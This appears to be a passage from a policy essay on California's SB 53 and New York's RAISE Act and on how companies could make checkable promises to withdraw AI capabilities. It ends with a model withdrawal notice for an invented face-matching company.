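California's SB 53 deals directly with internal use, which consumer law hardly touches. It has been in force since January 2026 as sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the state's Business and Professions Code, and it covers developers of the most powerful general models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

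Section 22757.12 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

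If a large laboratory announces that a model is too dangerous for anyone to use while its own engineers work with it every day, the announcement is probably a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. But if the laboratory says only that it has not "deployed" the model, it has a good defence, because the statute defines deploying as making a model available to a third party. A promise about internal use should therefore avoid the word "deploy".

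New York's RAISE Act, in Article 44-B of the General Business Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach, imposing duties on internal use and banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law would have applied to the promises by Amazon and IBM. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a false statement about police face matching falls well outside it. The public also can't read the summaries on internal use, because California exempts them from its public records law.

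The fines are also small. For Orrin, the invented face-matching company, only a penalty above 80 million dollars would cancel the gain from hiding settings. A single million-dollar fine would make almost no difference, although a company that repeated a false statement might face several.

### What companies say this would cost

One reasonable objection companies have to promising more than the law requires is that a full list of settings might reveal customers, partners and unreleased products. But most checks don't need names. A company that reports "forty-one casino and shop chains" shows that the business continues without identifying any of them. SB 53 offers a model for the remaining secrets. A developer may redact trade secrets from a published document, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

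A company can object on security grounds to explaining how its safeguards work, because an attacker who knows which words trigger a filter can avoid them. That objection is weaker against a notice that only has to list where the company has withdrawn the capability. An outside tester can check whether the capability is still available there without publishing any method that got past the safeguards.

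A cloud company may also say that it can't see what its customers do. The honest course is then to promise less and state the limit, for example by saying that it has closed certain accounts but doesn't inspect the contents of others.

The most serious objection is that requiring stricter promises would lead companies to make fewer of them. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this for some companies. In Orrin's accounts, an open, narrow promise leaves the company only 6 million dollars a year better off than if it changed nothing. If testing and reporting cost more than that, Orrin would do better to leave the app running and announce nothing.

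A harsh remedy could have the same effect. Suppose Orrin must pay 100 million dollars for any failure and has a 10 per cent chance of making an honest engineering mistake each year. The expected cost of 10 million is more than the 6 million it gains by making the promise. The payment should therefore apply to concealment and neglect, while a company that finds a fault and quickly repairs it should have to do little more than report it.

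Even a well-designed notice will deter some companies from making promises. A promise that nobody can check has limited value to the public, but it may still protect some people, as the first limits on the Grok account did. Where the harm is serious enough, lawmakers shouldn't depend on companies volunteering. They can require companies to list the settings where they offer a capability, whether or not they have announced a withdrawal, so that a company can't avoid disclosure by staying silent.

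### A model withdrawal notice

In this version, Orrin closes its phone app and its police business and keeps the rest. The notice defines police broadly enough to include a body like the FBI, and it covers face matching no matter who wrote the software, a point IBM's letter left open. It also deals with customers who search on behalf of the police, a loophole that private cameras created in New Orleans. The names, dates and figures in the notice are invented.

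**Orrin: withdrawal of face matching, 1 February 2027**

- Capability: Comparing a face in a picture or video with one or more other faces, to identify someone or to check whether two faces belong to the same person. This notice covers the capability under any product name, including when Orrin uses another company's software.
- Police: Any public body that investigates crimes or can arrest or detain people, at local, regional or national level, and any contractor working for one.
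- Countries: All.

| Setting | From 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Phone app | Closed to everyone |
| Police customers | Closed to new customers; existing contracts end by 31 August 2027 |
| Programming interface | Open to other customers after Orrin has checked who they are |
| Casinos and shops | Open; 41 customers |
| Resellers and partners | Open; 3 partners, which may not supply police |
| Orrin's own staff | Open to 20 named employees, for accuracy tests and investigations of misuse |

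- Searches for others: Customers and partners may not run a search for police or give them the result, except under the exception below.
- Exception: A court orders a particular search. Orrin will publish the number of these searches every three months, by country.
- End date: This promise lasts until 28 February 2030. Orrin will announce by 30 November 2029 whether it will renew it.
- Changes: Orrin will publish any change on this page 90 days before it takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side. It will email everyone who has subscribed to updates, and earlier versions will stay online.
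- Contract: These terms are part of every customer and partner agreement from 1 March 2027. If another Orrin document conflicts with this notice, the stricter wording applies.
- Outside testing: Twice a year, a tester chosen by a panel of civil-liberties groups will make at least 300 requests in the closed app and inspect the list of customers, partners and staff with access. Orrin will pay a fixed fee in advance. The tester will publish the results without Orrin's approval. Orrin may remove only customers' names and details that would help someone defeat its security, and the tester will state how many passages it removed.
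- Reports from the public: Anyone may report a suspected breach. Orrin will publish an answer within 14 days.
- Remedy: If face matching is available in a closed setting, Orrin will switch it off within seven days of learning about it and publish when it began, how many searches people ran and who at Orrin knew. Orrin will pay its customers 100 million dollars if it misses that deadline, left a setting off this list, or knew about the breach and did not disclose it. An independent arbitrator with access to Orrin's records will decide disputes, and any customer may bring one.
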